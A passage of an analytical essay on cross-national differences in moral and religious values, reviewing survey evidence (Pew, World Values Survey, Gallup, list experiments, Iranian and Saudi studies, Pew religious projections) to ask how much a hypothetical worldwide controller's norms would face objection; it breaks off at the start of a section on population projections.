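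Across countries, these attitudes are closely correlated. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that two dimensions account for 81% of the differences between nations on 40 values. A country's position on the main dimension correlates closely with its score on Welzel's emancipative values, which include gender equality and sexual freedom. There are many exceptions. Brazil and Turkey, for example, have opposite priorities on abortion and homosexuality.

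The pattern is looser among individuals. Evans and colleagues report that people who say religion is very important in their lives are generally more likely than their compatriots to disapprove of Pew's nine behaviours. But the link's strength seems to vary by culture. The psychologist Jasper Van Assche and his colleagues found that religious people scored higher on sexism and anti-gay sentiment mainly in Western cultures, and that the link was often absent elsewhere, according to PsyPost's *New study highlights the role of cultural variations*. This may be because the most devout people in a country like Indonesia, where 93% of people disapprove of homosexuality, can't disapprove much more than everyone else.

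The most obvious explanation for the cluster is religious teaching. Believers learn rules about marriage, raising children and sexual behavior from clergy and scripture, and come to accept them. If this is the main cause, believers' views should follow their religion's doctrine, and people who leave a religion should become more permissive afterwards.

The psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban proposed in 2013 that much of the influence runs the other way, with people moving towards or away from religion according to how they want to live. Someone who marries early and has several children has a lot to lose if a spouse strays, and benefits when the neighbours frown on casual sex. A religious congregation offers such a person strict norms and help with the children. Someone who puts off marriage and has several partners gets little from a congregation except disapproval. On this view,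 changes in people's family lives should come before changes in their faith, and religious people should differ from other people more in their views on sex than in their views on theft or lying.

Other accounts attribute both religiosity and strict family norms to a third factor, such as dependence on kin. Where people depend on relatives for work, land and care in old age, parents have strong reasons to control whom their children marry and to teach obedience. If so, family norms should be traditional even where religion is weak, as long as relatives still depend on one another.

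Insecurity may also explain why these values cluster, an idea that Norris and Inglehart have developed. They argue that people who live with poverty, disease or violence look for comfort in religion and hold on to strict rules, including norms that favour large families. If so, religiosity and strict norms should fade together as life becomes safer, perhaps a generation later.

The available evidence doesn't settle which of these theories is right, but it is hard to reconcile with simple versions of them. Official doctrine is a poor guide to what church members believe. The Catholic Church has a much stricter teaching on divorce than most Protestant churches do, yet in Canada, according to Evans and colleagues, 15% of Catholics and 16% of Protestants call divorce morally unacceptable. Catholic teaching also condemns homosexual acts, but in the United States only 34% of Catholics call homosexuality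 wrong, compared with 59% of Protestants. People's views may depend more on what they hear from their own pastor and friends than on their church's written doctrine.

South Korea is a problem for the insecurity account because the country is rich and safe, yet a majority still disapproves of homosexuality. The kinship account fits this case better. But South Korea is only one country, and a defender of the insecurity account could answer that older Koreans grew up poor.

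Weeden and Kurzban's proposal fits Van Assche's finding fairly well. Where people can easily leave a religion, those who stay will tend to like its rules, so faith and sexual attitudes should be most closely linked in the West. The proposal also fits the fact that countries differ much less on bribery and theft than on sex. But a defender of religious teaching can reply that courts, schools and employers also teach people not to steal, so believers have no reason to stand out on theft.

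To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, which the World Values Survey doesn't do, and see whether their faith, their family life or their views change first. The answer would matter in the long term. A controller in charge of the schools and pulpits could wear down objections within a generation or two if teaching is the main cause, but preaching would have much less effect if people choose their religion to suit the family life they want.

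### Religion or country

In *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) used the cultural fixation index to test whether people resemble their fellow believers or their fellow citizens. They divided 243,118 respondents in 88 countries by religious tradition and level of commitment, and measured the distance between the groups.

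Religion and country both predicted how alike people were. People who shared a religion and a level of commitment were more alike than people who did not, even across borders and even when the team left out questions explicitly about religion. The similarity also remained after controls for demographic differences, geographic and linguistic distance, and government restrictions on religion. But country was the stronger predictor. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A* about the research, co-author Ara Norenzayan describes the differences between countries as "much larger" than those between religious affiliations.

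Evans and colleagues found that views on abortion vary widely by country, even among people of the same religion. The share of Christians who call abortion morally unacceptable ranges from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain within Europe, and it is a majority in the African and Latin American countries surveyed. Muslims in Indonesia and Israel differ by about 60 points. Most adults with no religion in Brazil and South Africa say abortion is wrong, a larger share than among Spanish Christians, while about one in ten or fewer unaffiliated adults across Europe say so.

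Some of this variation arises because the same religious label means different things in different countries. Many Swedes who call themselves Christian rarely go to church, while a Kenyan Christian is likely to be far more devout. Comparing the two mixes religion with religiosity, so White and colleagues separated people by commitment as well as by tradition.

Comparing the effects of religion and country can also understate the effect of religion. Nearly nine in ten Indonesians are Muslim, so when Indonesia differs from Sweden, some of the apparent effect of country may be due to Islam. Centuries of Lutheran teaching also shaped Sweden's laws and the schools that atheists now attend. The finding that country matters more is best read as a claim that where people live predicts their moral views better than which religion they name.

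Cindel White, the lead author, says in the same *Q&A* that followers of Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism and Judaism held quite similar values overall, and differed more from followers of local folk religions. She also found that people with little religious commitment resembled one another across countries, which she takes as a sign of an emerging global secular culture. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, Christians, Jews and Buddhists were close to the non-religious in many respects, while Hindus and Druze were far from them. Geography may explain part of this, since most Hindus live in India, and many Christians, Jews and Buddhists have non-religious neighbours.

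## Repeated surveys: whether the gaps are widening

The surveys described so far compare societies at roughly one point in time. A controller's norms would last for decades or longer, so how opinion is changing also matters. Some objections to a common set of rules might fade without pressure from the controller if societies are becoming more alike, but the same rules could come to seem alien to more people if societies are moving apart.

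In a 2024 study, Jackson and Medvedev tested whether the gaps in values between societies are widening. They used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, each of which took part in at least two waves between 1981 and 2022. From the survey's roughly 1,000 questions, they chose 40 that were about values and had been asked in all seven waves.

### How the spread between countries has changed

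The questions have different scales, so Jackson and Medvedev converted every answer to a number from 0 to 1. On the ten-point "justifiable" scale, for example, an answer of 4 becomes (4 − 1) ÷ 9 = 0.33. They then averaged the answers within each country and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each wave. If two countries average 0.4 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.1. If they later average 0.2 and 0.8, it rises to 0.3, an increase of 200%.

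By this measure, 27 of the 40 values diverged. That count alone is not overwhelming evidence of widening, since about 20 would show some rise by chance if there were no underlying trend. But on a few questions the spread grew greatly between the first and last waves, by 141% for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven values with the strongest upward trends. The widening therefore covers decisions about ending one's own life as well as sex and family.

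The exact percentages depend on which countries took part. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had data from 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last, and adding poorer countries can increase the spread even if nobody changes their mind. The divergence remained when they repeated their tests on countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves, and on a fixed set of 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. But it was small when averaged over all 40 values, because countries have moved far apart on a handful of questions and barely at all on many others. In the fixed set, the typical distance between a country and the global median grew by only about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the 1990s and the 2000s.

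Some of the widening on homosexuality may also reflect how little countries differed at the start. When almost everyone condemns something, all the country averages are near the bottom of the scale, so any country where opinion changes will increase the spread.

On the seven values that diverged most, opinion in Europe, Oceania and the Americas kept moving towards individual freedom, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Rich countries are now further from the global median than poor ones, and Swedish and Norwegian norms are among the least typical in the world.

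The gap between two countries can widen because they move in opposite directions or because one changes more than the other. Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Between each country's first survey and the latest data, the share of people choosing it as an important quality for children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The two countries already differed widely on divorce, and the gap grew because Australia's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74 while Pakistan's rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

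Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both Canada and Hong Kong between about 2000 and 2020, but it rose more in Canada. The average went from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half, from 0.20 to 0.30. Hong Kong's average in about 2020 was still slightly below Canada's two decades earlier.

Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values. The link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength between the first and last survey waves. If this continues, objections to a controller's norms would increasingly come from whole regions.

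### Religion, and the recent slowdown

Countries have diverged more clearly on family and sexual norms than on religiosity. Jackson and Medvedev measured how closely each of the 40 questions was related to Welzel's two indices. The more closely a question was related to emancipative values, the faster countries diverged on it (a correlation of 0.54). For the sacred-secular dimension, the correlation was 0.19 and not statistically significant.

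This doesn't prove that religiosity has stayed the same. With 40 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.13 to 0.47, so a moderate link is possible. The sacred-secular dimension is also only partly about religion, and countries did diverge on whether children should learn religious faith. According to Inglehart's later chapter, *Secularization Accelerates in High-Income Countries*, people in 33 of 49 countries became more religious between 1981 and 2007, after which the main trend reversed.

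The divergence has also slowed. On the seven values that diverged most, the spread rose clearly until the fifth wave, in the late 2000s, and then levelled off. In the fixed set of 33 countries, Jackson and Medvedev found no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. In their other models, the divergence appears to slow gradually rather than stop at a particular point.

### Will other countries follow the West?

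If insecurity keeps strict norms in place, the gaps should close as poorer countries become safer. Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart (2017), in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, describe the loosening of strict norms as a move from "pro-fertility norms" to "individual-choice norms". In a book chapter with the same title, Inglehart (2018) writes that pro-fertility norms emphasise traditional gender roles and stigmatise any sexual behaviour not linked with reproduction. Under individual-choice norms, people accept gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

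On this account, pro-fertility norms require severe self-denial, and people who grow up secure are less willing to accept it. Basic values normally change only as younger generations replace older ones, so the effects of security take decades to appear. Inglehart and colleagues estimate that changes such as the legalisation of same-sex marriage came 40 to 50 years after Western societies first became rich and secure, which happened after the Second World War.

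Once enough people accept the new norms, the pressure to conform reverses. Where a man might once have hidden his acceptance of a gay colleague because his neighbours disapproved, someone who disapproves might now hide it. Norms can then change much faster than younger generations replace older ones.

Inglehart and colleagues tested these claims on surveys from 80 countries between 1981 and 2014. But they estimated the lag from Western history, where much else changed in the same decades, including contraception and women's employment. The theory is also hard to refute because the lag is so long. In South Korea, which became rich late in the twentieth century, the big changes might not come until the 2030s or 2040s.

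### Why a widening gap does not settle the question

If change starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down near the top, it follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose two groups of countries follow exactly the same curve, but the second group is 40 years behind. The share of people who accept some behaviour in year *t* is

acceptance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.1(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the year in which acceptance reaches 50%. For the first group *t*₀ is 30, and for the second it is 70.

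| Year | First group | Second group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| 20 | 27% | 1% | 26 |
| 40 | 73% | 5% | 68 |
| 50 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 60 | 95% | 27% | 68 |
| 80 | 99% | 73% | 26 |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 5 |

The gap grows from 5 points to 76 in the first 50 years, then shrinks back to 5 in the next 50. A researcher who studied only the first 50 years might well conclude that the two groups would end up with permanently different ways of life.

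Suppose the second group never changes. In year 40 the gap would be 73 points instead of 68, a difference that new question wording or a new interview method could easily produce. We therefore can't distinguish a lag from a lasting split by a widening gap alone. The recent levelling off in Jackson and Medvedev's data doesn't settle the question either, because the gap levels off around year 50, before shrinking, if the second group is catching up, but also levels off if the first group reaches the top and the second stays where it is.

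The best evidence is what the more traditional countries do next. After year 50, they should be changing faster than the leaders.

If the gap is a lag, a controller who permanently imposed the first group's norms on everyone in year 50 would do so when disagreement was at its peak, and the second group's grandchildren might have chosen those norms anyway. A controller who permanently imposed the second group's norms would stop a change that was about to speed up. If the split is lasting, waiting would not reduce the objections to either set of norms.

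*World Value Drift*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, reads Jackson and Medvedev's results as evidence that the rest of the world is not following the West, and treats this as mildly good news because it preserves some diversity of values. But the post also says that elites around the world are probably much closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. If so, other societies would still follow the West, but later and through their elites. The post gives no data on elites, and ordinary people have sometimes turned against an elite's values.

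### Divorce since 2013

Pew asked people in 22 countries about the morality of several behaviours in both 2013 and 2025 (in India, the first survey ran into early 2014). Evans and colleagues report that in half of these countries, people have become less likely to call divorce morally unacceptable.

Disapproval changed most in Kenya, where it fell from 59% to 30%. It fell by about ten points in Indonesia and Mexico, and from 61% to 55% in Nigeria. If the gap exists because some countries are changing later than others, these are the kinds of country where disapproval should be falling now. In France, Germany and Sweden it is already at 6% or less and cannot fall much further, so Kenya must be closer to them than it was.

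The change in Kenya is also too fast to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones. If four in ten Kenyan adults in 2025 had been too young for the 2013 survey, none of them disapproved of divorce, and everyone else had kept their old views, disapproval would still be about 35%. Unless the two samples differed in some important way, many Kenyans must have changed their minds, which fits Inglehart's argument about a tipping point.

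India moved in the other direction. Disapproval of divorce rose from 53% to 65%, mostly because more women came to disapprove. India was growing richer in this period, so disapproval should have fallen if greater wealth and security simply make people more accepting. Even if growth takes decades to affect values, the rise is hard to fit to a curve on which acceptance never falls. India also has more people than the other four countries combined.

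Evans and colleagues report that moral views of homosexuality and abortion softened in "several countries". There is little sign of this where disapproval is strongest. Disapproval of homosexuality is still so close to 100% in Indonesia and Nigeria that it can have fallen by at most seven and four points, respectively, since 2013. Indonesians have clearly become more tolerant of divorce, so individual-choice norms don't necessarily spread together.

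### Acceptance of gay people

The longest series on acceptance of LGBTI people comes from the Williams Institute, a research centre on sexual orientation and law at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its Global Acceptance Index combines surveys from 11 sources, including the World Values Survey, Pew and Gallup, into a single score for each country. The 2021 edition, *Social Acceptance of LGBTI People in 175 Countries and Locations*, uses data up to 2020 and appears to support a lasting split. It reports that acceptance has risen in 56 places since the early 1980s, fallen in 57 and stayed the same in 62. In the decade before 2020, acceptance rose in the most accepting countries and fell in the least accepting.

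The institute's announcement, *Iceland, Norway, and the Netherlands have the highest levels of LGBTI acceptance*, also reports that acceptance in China, Iran and Russia was lower in 2020 than in 1990. In Japan and India it rose until the mid-2000s, then fell slightly and levelled off. If these estimates are right, acceptance has not followed the same path in every country.

But the index is too unstable to be strong evidence. The institute's announcement of the 2019 edition, *Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway have the highest levels of LGBT acceptance*, reported increases in 131 of 174 countries, or 75%. Two years later the figure was 32%. Public opinion can't have changed that much in two years. The institute had added surveys, including questions about transgender and intersex people, and had changed its statistical model.

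The underlying data are also sparse. The 2021 edition covers 175 places over 37 years with 6,198 results, each for one question in one country in one year. That averages less than one result per place per year, and some places have far more than others. For countries with few surveys, the scores rely heavily on the model.

Since 2006, Gallup has asked people whether their local area is a good place for gay and lesbian people to live. Because this is a single question, changes in the answers are easier to interpret. Gallup's *Global Acceptance of Gay and Lesbian People* (2026) reports that in the 32 countries with data that have legalised same-sex marriage since 2006, the median share who said yes rose from under half in 2006 and 2007 to 73% in 2015. It then rose only slightly, to 76% in 2025. In countries without same-sex marriage, the figure was low and flat until 2017 and then rose gradually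 to 26%.

The gap in 2025 was 50 points. It must have been more than 47 in 2015, because acceptance in the second group was then below 26%. It has therefore grown by less than three points in a decade, and it may well have shrunk. Acceptance is rising more slowly in the leading societies and has begun to rise in some of the others, as the lag reading predicts.

Regions that trail in acceptance of gay people are not all changing at the same pace. In East, South and Southeast Asia, about half of people now say their area is a good place for gay people, and acceptance rose faster in the past decade than before. Only 12% say the same in sub-Saharan Africa, and 5% in the former Soviet countries. These parts of Asia seem to be following the more accepting regions with a delay. Sub-Saharan Africa and the former Soviet countries could remain different, or they could be in the slow early stage of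 the same rise, and it may take decades to find out which.

Gallup's question has its own weaknesses, because a person can think homosexuality wrong and still say that gay people live comfortably in the neighbourhood, and because Gallup cannot ask it in several Middle Eastern and North African countries. Gallup also groups countries by whether they have since legalised same-sex marriage. Countries where opinion became more favourable were more likely to legalise it, so the two groups look more different than they would if Gallup had grouped them in 2006.

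Laws may speed up the change as well as follow it. Gallup compared opinion shortly before and after legalisation in the 26 countries with enough data. Acceptance rose significantly in 16, did not change significantly in nine, and fell in Colombia, from 54% to 48%. Gallup thinks that law and opinion influence each other. If so, countries that never pass such laws may change more slowly, and a controller who banned such laws might turn a temporary gap into a lasting one.

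Even among the leaders, acceptance may not keep rising. In Ipsos' *LGBT+ Pride 2026* (2026), 52% of people across the countries surveyed supported laws against discrimination towards LGBT people in jobs, education, housing and social services, compared with 57% in 2021 and 51% in 2025. The question covers transgender people too, so the fall since 2021 may be a poor measure of views on homosexuality alone. But if support can settle at about half, large minorities would still object to whatever norm a controller chose, even if the followers caught up with the leaders.

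## Tests of whether the measured gaps are real

The comparisons so far take people's answers at face value. But the same question can mean different things in different places, and people don't always say what they think. Either problem could make the gaps between countries look larger or smaller than they are, and researchers have tested for both.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing

Suppose the word for "justifiable" in one language means something closer to "praiseworthy". Speakers of that language will give divorce a lower score than equally tolerant people elsewhere, and this difference in wording will look like a difference in values. A measure avoids this problem if it has measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in.

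The usual test requires several questions about the same attitude. Researchers assume that each answer follows a simple equation:

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + noise

Here *b* is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and *a* is the starting point. Researchers estimate both for each country from the average answers and from how strongly answers to different questions correlate. If *b* is the same everywhere but *a* is 1 in one country and 3 in another, the averages will be two points apart even if the attitudes are identical. Comparing averages is therefore safe only if *a* and *b* are about equal in all countries.

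Welzel's index of emancipative values has a poor record on such tests. The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods published an early one in 2016. They found that the statistical model fitted badly and that the measures were not invariant, according to slides by the sociologist Boris Sokolov (2015, *Index of Emancipative Values*). Rudnev (2016, *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*) recalls that he and a colleague had tried something similar, but the countries differed so much that their models never reached a solution.

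In a 2018 article, Sokolov confirmed that the index is not comparable across countries or larger cultural zones, and argued that it mixes several kinds of values. But he found that one part of it, the "choice" group on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, can be compared across countries. He tested this part with a more lenient method than the usual one, allowing *a* and *b* to differ slightly between countries.

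Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) reject the test itself in *Non-invariance?* They argue that much of the apparent failure is an arithmetic result of using answer scales with a top and a bottom. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the bottom, the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate much with anything.

Suppose half the people in a country accept divorce and the same half accept homosexuality. The correlation between the two answers is then 1. In another country, half accept divorce but only 2% accept homosexuality. Even if everyone in that 2% also accepts divorce, the correlation is only 0.14. An invariance test could treat this difference as a sign that the questions mean different things in the two countries, although everyone may have understood them in the same way.

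Welzel regards his index as formative, so he doesn't expect its parts to correlate with one another. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), he and Inglehart propose judging an index mainly by how well it relates to variables outside it.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Bart Meuleman and others replied that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect, and that Welzel's group gave too little theoretical reason for treating values this way. Fischer, Karl and colleagues made a simpler objection in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (2023). If the thermometers in half of all cities read three degrees too high, the readings will still correlate with ice-cream sales, but a comparison of two cities may be wrong. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert held to their position in *Against the Mainstream*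 (2023) and offered a mathematical proof of the arithmetic effect.

Both sides seem partly right. The arithmetic is sound, so a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently, though they may have. A small difference between two countries on the full index is therefore weak evidence that their values differ.

### Single questions

The dispute matters less for single questions, which most of the comparisons in the earlier sections use. The usual invariance test relies on the relations among several questions, so it cannot check one alone. The best statistical support for the question on homosexuality is Sokolov's finding that it can be compared across countries as part of the choice group.

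Agreement between surveys that use different words is also evidence that the gaps are real. Sweden has the highest average on the three choice questions, which ask how "justifiable" something is. It also ties for the lowest share of people in Pew's survey who call homosexuality "morally unacceptable", so one badly translated word can't explain both results.

Misunderstandings would also have to be very large to produce the biggest gaps. In the World Values Survey counts given earlier, 80% of Andorrans but only 2% of Jordanians rated homosexuality between 6 and 10. If a harsh translation had lowered every Jordanian's answer by two steps, correcting for it would put at most 10% of Jordanians in that range, and the gap would still be at least 70 points.

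The real gap may be larger than the measured one, because the 90% of Jordanians who chose 1 could not go any lower, however strongly they felt.

Questions about broad ideas, such as "religion" or "equality", are more vulnerable to misunderstanding than questions about particular acts.

### Asking without making people confess

People may understand a question and still answer it falsely. Researchers often test for this with a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without stating it directly.

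Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,200 people into two groups of 600. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person says how many are true, but not which. The other group sees the same four statements plus "I would be unhappy to have a gay manager". If the average count is 2.1 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.5, so about 50% of people would be unhappy. If only 35% admit this when asked directly, about 15% are hiding it.

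Nobody can tell what a particular person thinks unless that person says that none or all of the statements are true. But the estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, compared with about three points for a direct question to all 1,200 people.

Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, used this method in the United States. People in both groups answered anonymously on their own computers, so they already had more privacy than in most polls. The list still raised measured disapproval of an openly gay manager by 67%, and measured support for letting employers discriminate by sexual orientation when hiring by 71%. Disapproval of a gay manager rose from 16% to 27%, according to Towleroad's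 *New Study Finds Polls May Underestimate Anti-Gay Attitudes, Size of LGBT Population* (2013).

The share who said they were not heterosexual also rose, from 11% to 19%. Some Americans seem to have felt pressure to hide being gay, and others to hide their dislike of gay people.

As a check, Coffman and colleagues also used lists to test eight statements that people have little reason to lie about, and found no significant effect for seven of them. But the participants were not a representative sample of Americans, so the percentages are not national estimates. One answer also moved the other way, as people were less likely to call homosexuality a choice when the list hid their individual answers.

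The error may be larger in Chile. Listo, Muñoz and Sansone (2025), in *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, recruited a large, nationally representative sample there and asked about gay supervisors, co-workers and customers. They used two lists per topic, which makes the estimates more precise. In another version of the paper, they report that people understated their discomfort by 15 to 23 points.

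Errors of this size are unusual. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared about 30 years of list experiments, published and unpublished, with direct questions. The bias was typically below 10 points, and they found almost none for measures of prejudice. Researchers presumably use list experiments mostly where they expect people to lie, so the bias on ordinary questions may be even smaller.

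Blair and colleagues also explain when to expect a false answer. The respondent must have an audience in mind, which can be another person, a group or their own self-image. They must think this audience could learn or guess their answer and that it prefers a particular one. They must also expect a different answer to bring some harm, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence.

By this reasoning, the direction of the error depends on the country. In the American and Chilean experiments, the people who hid their views were uncomfortable with gay people. In Nigeria, where homosexual acts are a crime and Pew's interviewers visit people at home, people who see nothing wrong with homosexuality have the most reason to hide their views. A list experiment on this question in Nigeria or Indonesia would therefore be more informative than another one in the United States.

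Blair and colleagues found that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments. A controller who polled the population about new rules would probably get answers that were too favourable, and the more people feared the controller, the less the controller would learn from the poll.

### How many Iranians are Muslim?

Iran is an extreme case because the state puts heavy pressure on people to profess Islam. Its census counts 99.5% of the population as Muslim, according to The Conversation's *Iran's secular shift*.

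Maleki and Tamimi Arab (2020) report very different results in *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion*. Their Netherlands-based research group, GAMAAN, ran an anonymous online survey in June 2020. When people chose the label closest to their beliefs, 32.2% picked Shi'ite Muslim, 5% Sunni Muslim and 3.2% Sufi, or about 40% in total. Another 22.2% picked "none" and 8.8% picked atheist.

Much of the difference may arise because a census records official membership, while GAMAAN asked about personal belief. Someone from a Muslim family who believes in God but ignores the clergy could be counted as Muslim in the census and "spiritual" in the survey. People can also lose faith in Islam and still believe in God. In the survey, 78.3% said they believed in God, close to Pew's figure for Poland.

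The survey's main weakness is that GAMAAN didn't choose its sample at random. According to TRT World's *A secular Iran?*, it spread a link online, including through Shia, Kurdish, Arab and Sufi networks, and recipients chose whether to answer. People angry with the religious authorities may have been keener to take part. A co-founder of an Iran-focused human rights centre also funded the survey and worked on it, which may have affected who trusted it.

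The large number of responses doesn't solve this problem. GAMAAN reports 39,981 responses but an effective sample of only 1,911. A drop that large usually means that some kinds of people were scarce in the sample and analysts had to weight their answers very heavily. Weighting can correct for a shortage of old people, for example, but not if the old people who responded are less devout than old people in general.

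The survey also found that 7.7% of people called themselves Zoroastrian, after Iran's main religion before Islam. This looks strange because the census leaves at most 0.5% for all religions other than Islam combined. Some of these people may have picked the label to express pride in ancient Persia or opposition to the government, which would make it a poor guide to what they believe. The sample may also have been unusual.

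But a skewed sample is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The survey describes literate adults, who are about 85% of Iranian adults. If everyone else were Muslim, the Muslim share would rise from 40% to only about 49%. If people who don't identify as Muslim were instead five times as likely to end up in the survey as people who do, the true share would be about 77%. For the true share to be 99.5%, they would have to be nearly 300 times as likely.

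The survey therefore gives good reason to distrust the official figure, but not to believe that exactly 40% of Iranians are Muslim. GAMAAN says that telephone and face-to-face surveys also understate Iran's religious diversity. This is plausible, since a stranger on the telephone could be an official, but GAMAAN's results could differ from those surveys either because people answered more honestly or because different people took part.

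### Misjudging the neighbours

People who hide their views also mislead each other. If most people privately accept something but think their neighbours don't, they may all keep quiet and so confirm each other's mistake.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether married men in Saudi Arabia knew what other men thought about women working outside the home. Husbands there usually have the final say on whether their wives take a job. The researchers invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh to sessions of 30 people from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men were then rewarded for accurately guessing how many others in the room had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low, even though the average man knew half of the others.

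The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who had not heard the number, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found work.

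To test whether the men were just being polite to foreign academics, the researchers ran a national online survey of about 1,500 men that included a list experiment. Support was 82% overall and 80% by the list method, so few men seem to have been pretending. In the same survey, 92% of men underestimated how many others agreed.

In another national survey by the team, 4% of young married men had a wife who worked outside the home. Anyone who judged Saudi values by how people live would therefore have overestimated opposition to women working.

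The statement is mild, though, since a man can think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer his own wife to stay at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students in Riyadh that largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different on questions about how a mother's job affects her family.

As in Saudi Arabia, people elsewhere tend to underestimate support for women working outside the home. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, added similar questions to a Gallup survey of 66,214 people in 60 countries. Most people in every country agreed that women should have the freedom to work outside the home, from 61% in Pakistan to almost everyone in the United States. The average across countries was 91%, but people underestimated their compatriots' support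 by about 21 points. They underestimated men's support by 29 points and women's by 13.

Part of this underestimate is unavoidable, because where nearly everyone agrees, a wrong guess can only be too low. But this can't explain the results in Turkey and Tanzania, where more than 80% of men supported women's freedom to work and people thought most opposed it.

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked whether governments and companies should give women priority for leadership jobs. The usual order of countries reversed on this question, with support generally higher in countries where women are less equal. It was 94% in India and 28% in the Czech Republic. A ranking of countries on "gender equality" therefore depends heavily on which policy people are asked about.

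### How much of a 90-point gap could disappear?

The widest gap in Pew's 2025 survey was on homosexuality, which 5% of Swedes and 96% of Nigerians called morally unacceptable. Some people in each country may have given the locally approved answer instead of their own. The table shows what happens if this error is 10 or 23 points in both countries. Ten points is the upper end of what Blair and colleagues call typical, and 23 is the highest figure from Chile. The last column treats the two countries as equal in size.

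| Error in each country | Sweden | Nigeria | Gap (points) | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 96% | 91 | 0.83 |
| 10 points | 15% | 86% | 71 | 0.50 |
| 23 points | 28% | 73% | 45 | 0.20 |

Even the largest error would leave half the gap, with majorities still on opposite sides. Assuming an error that large is also pessimistic, because it would mean that more than four in five people who disagree with the local majority are hiding it. Nigerians would be evenly split only if 46% of them were pretending to disapprove, which is twice the highest figure from Chile.

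The between-country share of variance depends on the square of the gap between countries, so halving the gap cuts the share to about a quarter. Shares such as Pew's 0.33 for homosexuality are therefore more sensitive to dishonest answers than the percentages are.

Fear of disapproval probably makes countries look further apart on homosexuality and religion than they are. It may make them look closer together on questions where people everywhere feel pressure to give the same answer, such as whether women should be free to work. If Pakistanis exaggerate their support for this more than Americans do, the true gap is wider than the measured one, although the Saudi list experiment suggests that such exaggeration is small.

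Hidden opinions also make each country look more united than it is. In the last row of the table, more than a quarter of people in both Sweden and Nigeria disagree with most of their compatriots. A controller who imposed either country's norms on the world would find many more objectors there than the polls indicated.

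## Population projections: how religious the world will be

Even if everyone answers a survey honestly, it describes only people alive now. A controller who ruled for a century would mostly govern people who have not been born yet. How many of them will be religious depends on who has children and how many of those children keep their parents' religion as adults. Demographers can estimate both because nearly every country has a census or survey that records people's religion.

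### The count from 2010 to 2020

In *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) used more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and other sources to estimate the size of each religious group in 201 countries and territories. The work is part of a long-running Pew Research Center project. The unaffiliated are atheists, agnostics and people who answer "nothing in particular".

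| Group | People in 2020 | Share of the world | Change in number since 2010 | Change in share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 2.3 billion | 28.8% | +122 million | −1.8 |
| Muslims | 2.0 billion | 25.6% | +347 million | +1.8 |
| Unaffiliated | 1.9 billion | 24.2% | +270 million | +0.9 |
| Hindus | 1.2 billion | 14.9% | +126 million | about 0 |
| Buddhists | 324 million | 4.1% | −19 million | −0.8 |

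Jews (0.2%) and followers of all other religions (2.2%) make up the rest.

The share of people with any religion fell from 76.7% to 75.8%. Muslims gained mainly because they are young and have large families. The unaffiliated gained because more people left religion than joined one. Among adults under 55, 3.2 had left religion for every one who had joined a religion after growing up without one. Most of those who left had been Christians.

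No religious group is close to a majority of humanity, though 80% of people today live in a country where most others share their religious category. If a worldwide controller adopted any official religion, at least seven in ten people would belong to a different religion or to none. Official atheism would be no more representative, since only a quarter of people are unaffiliated and many of those are not atheists.

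The worldwide figure for the unaffiliated also depends heavily on China, where 90% of people name no religion. China has about two-thirds of the world's unaffiliated people. In the rest of the world, about one person in ten is unaffiliated.

The accuracy of the count depends on the answers people give. For Iran, Hackett and colleagues use the official census rather than the GAMAAN surveys, because GAMAAN has no figures from around 2010 to measure change against and no other organisation has replicated its results.

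### How a projection works

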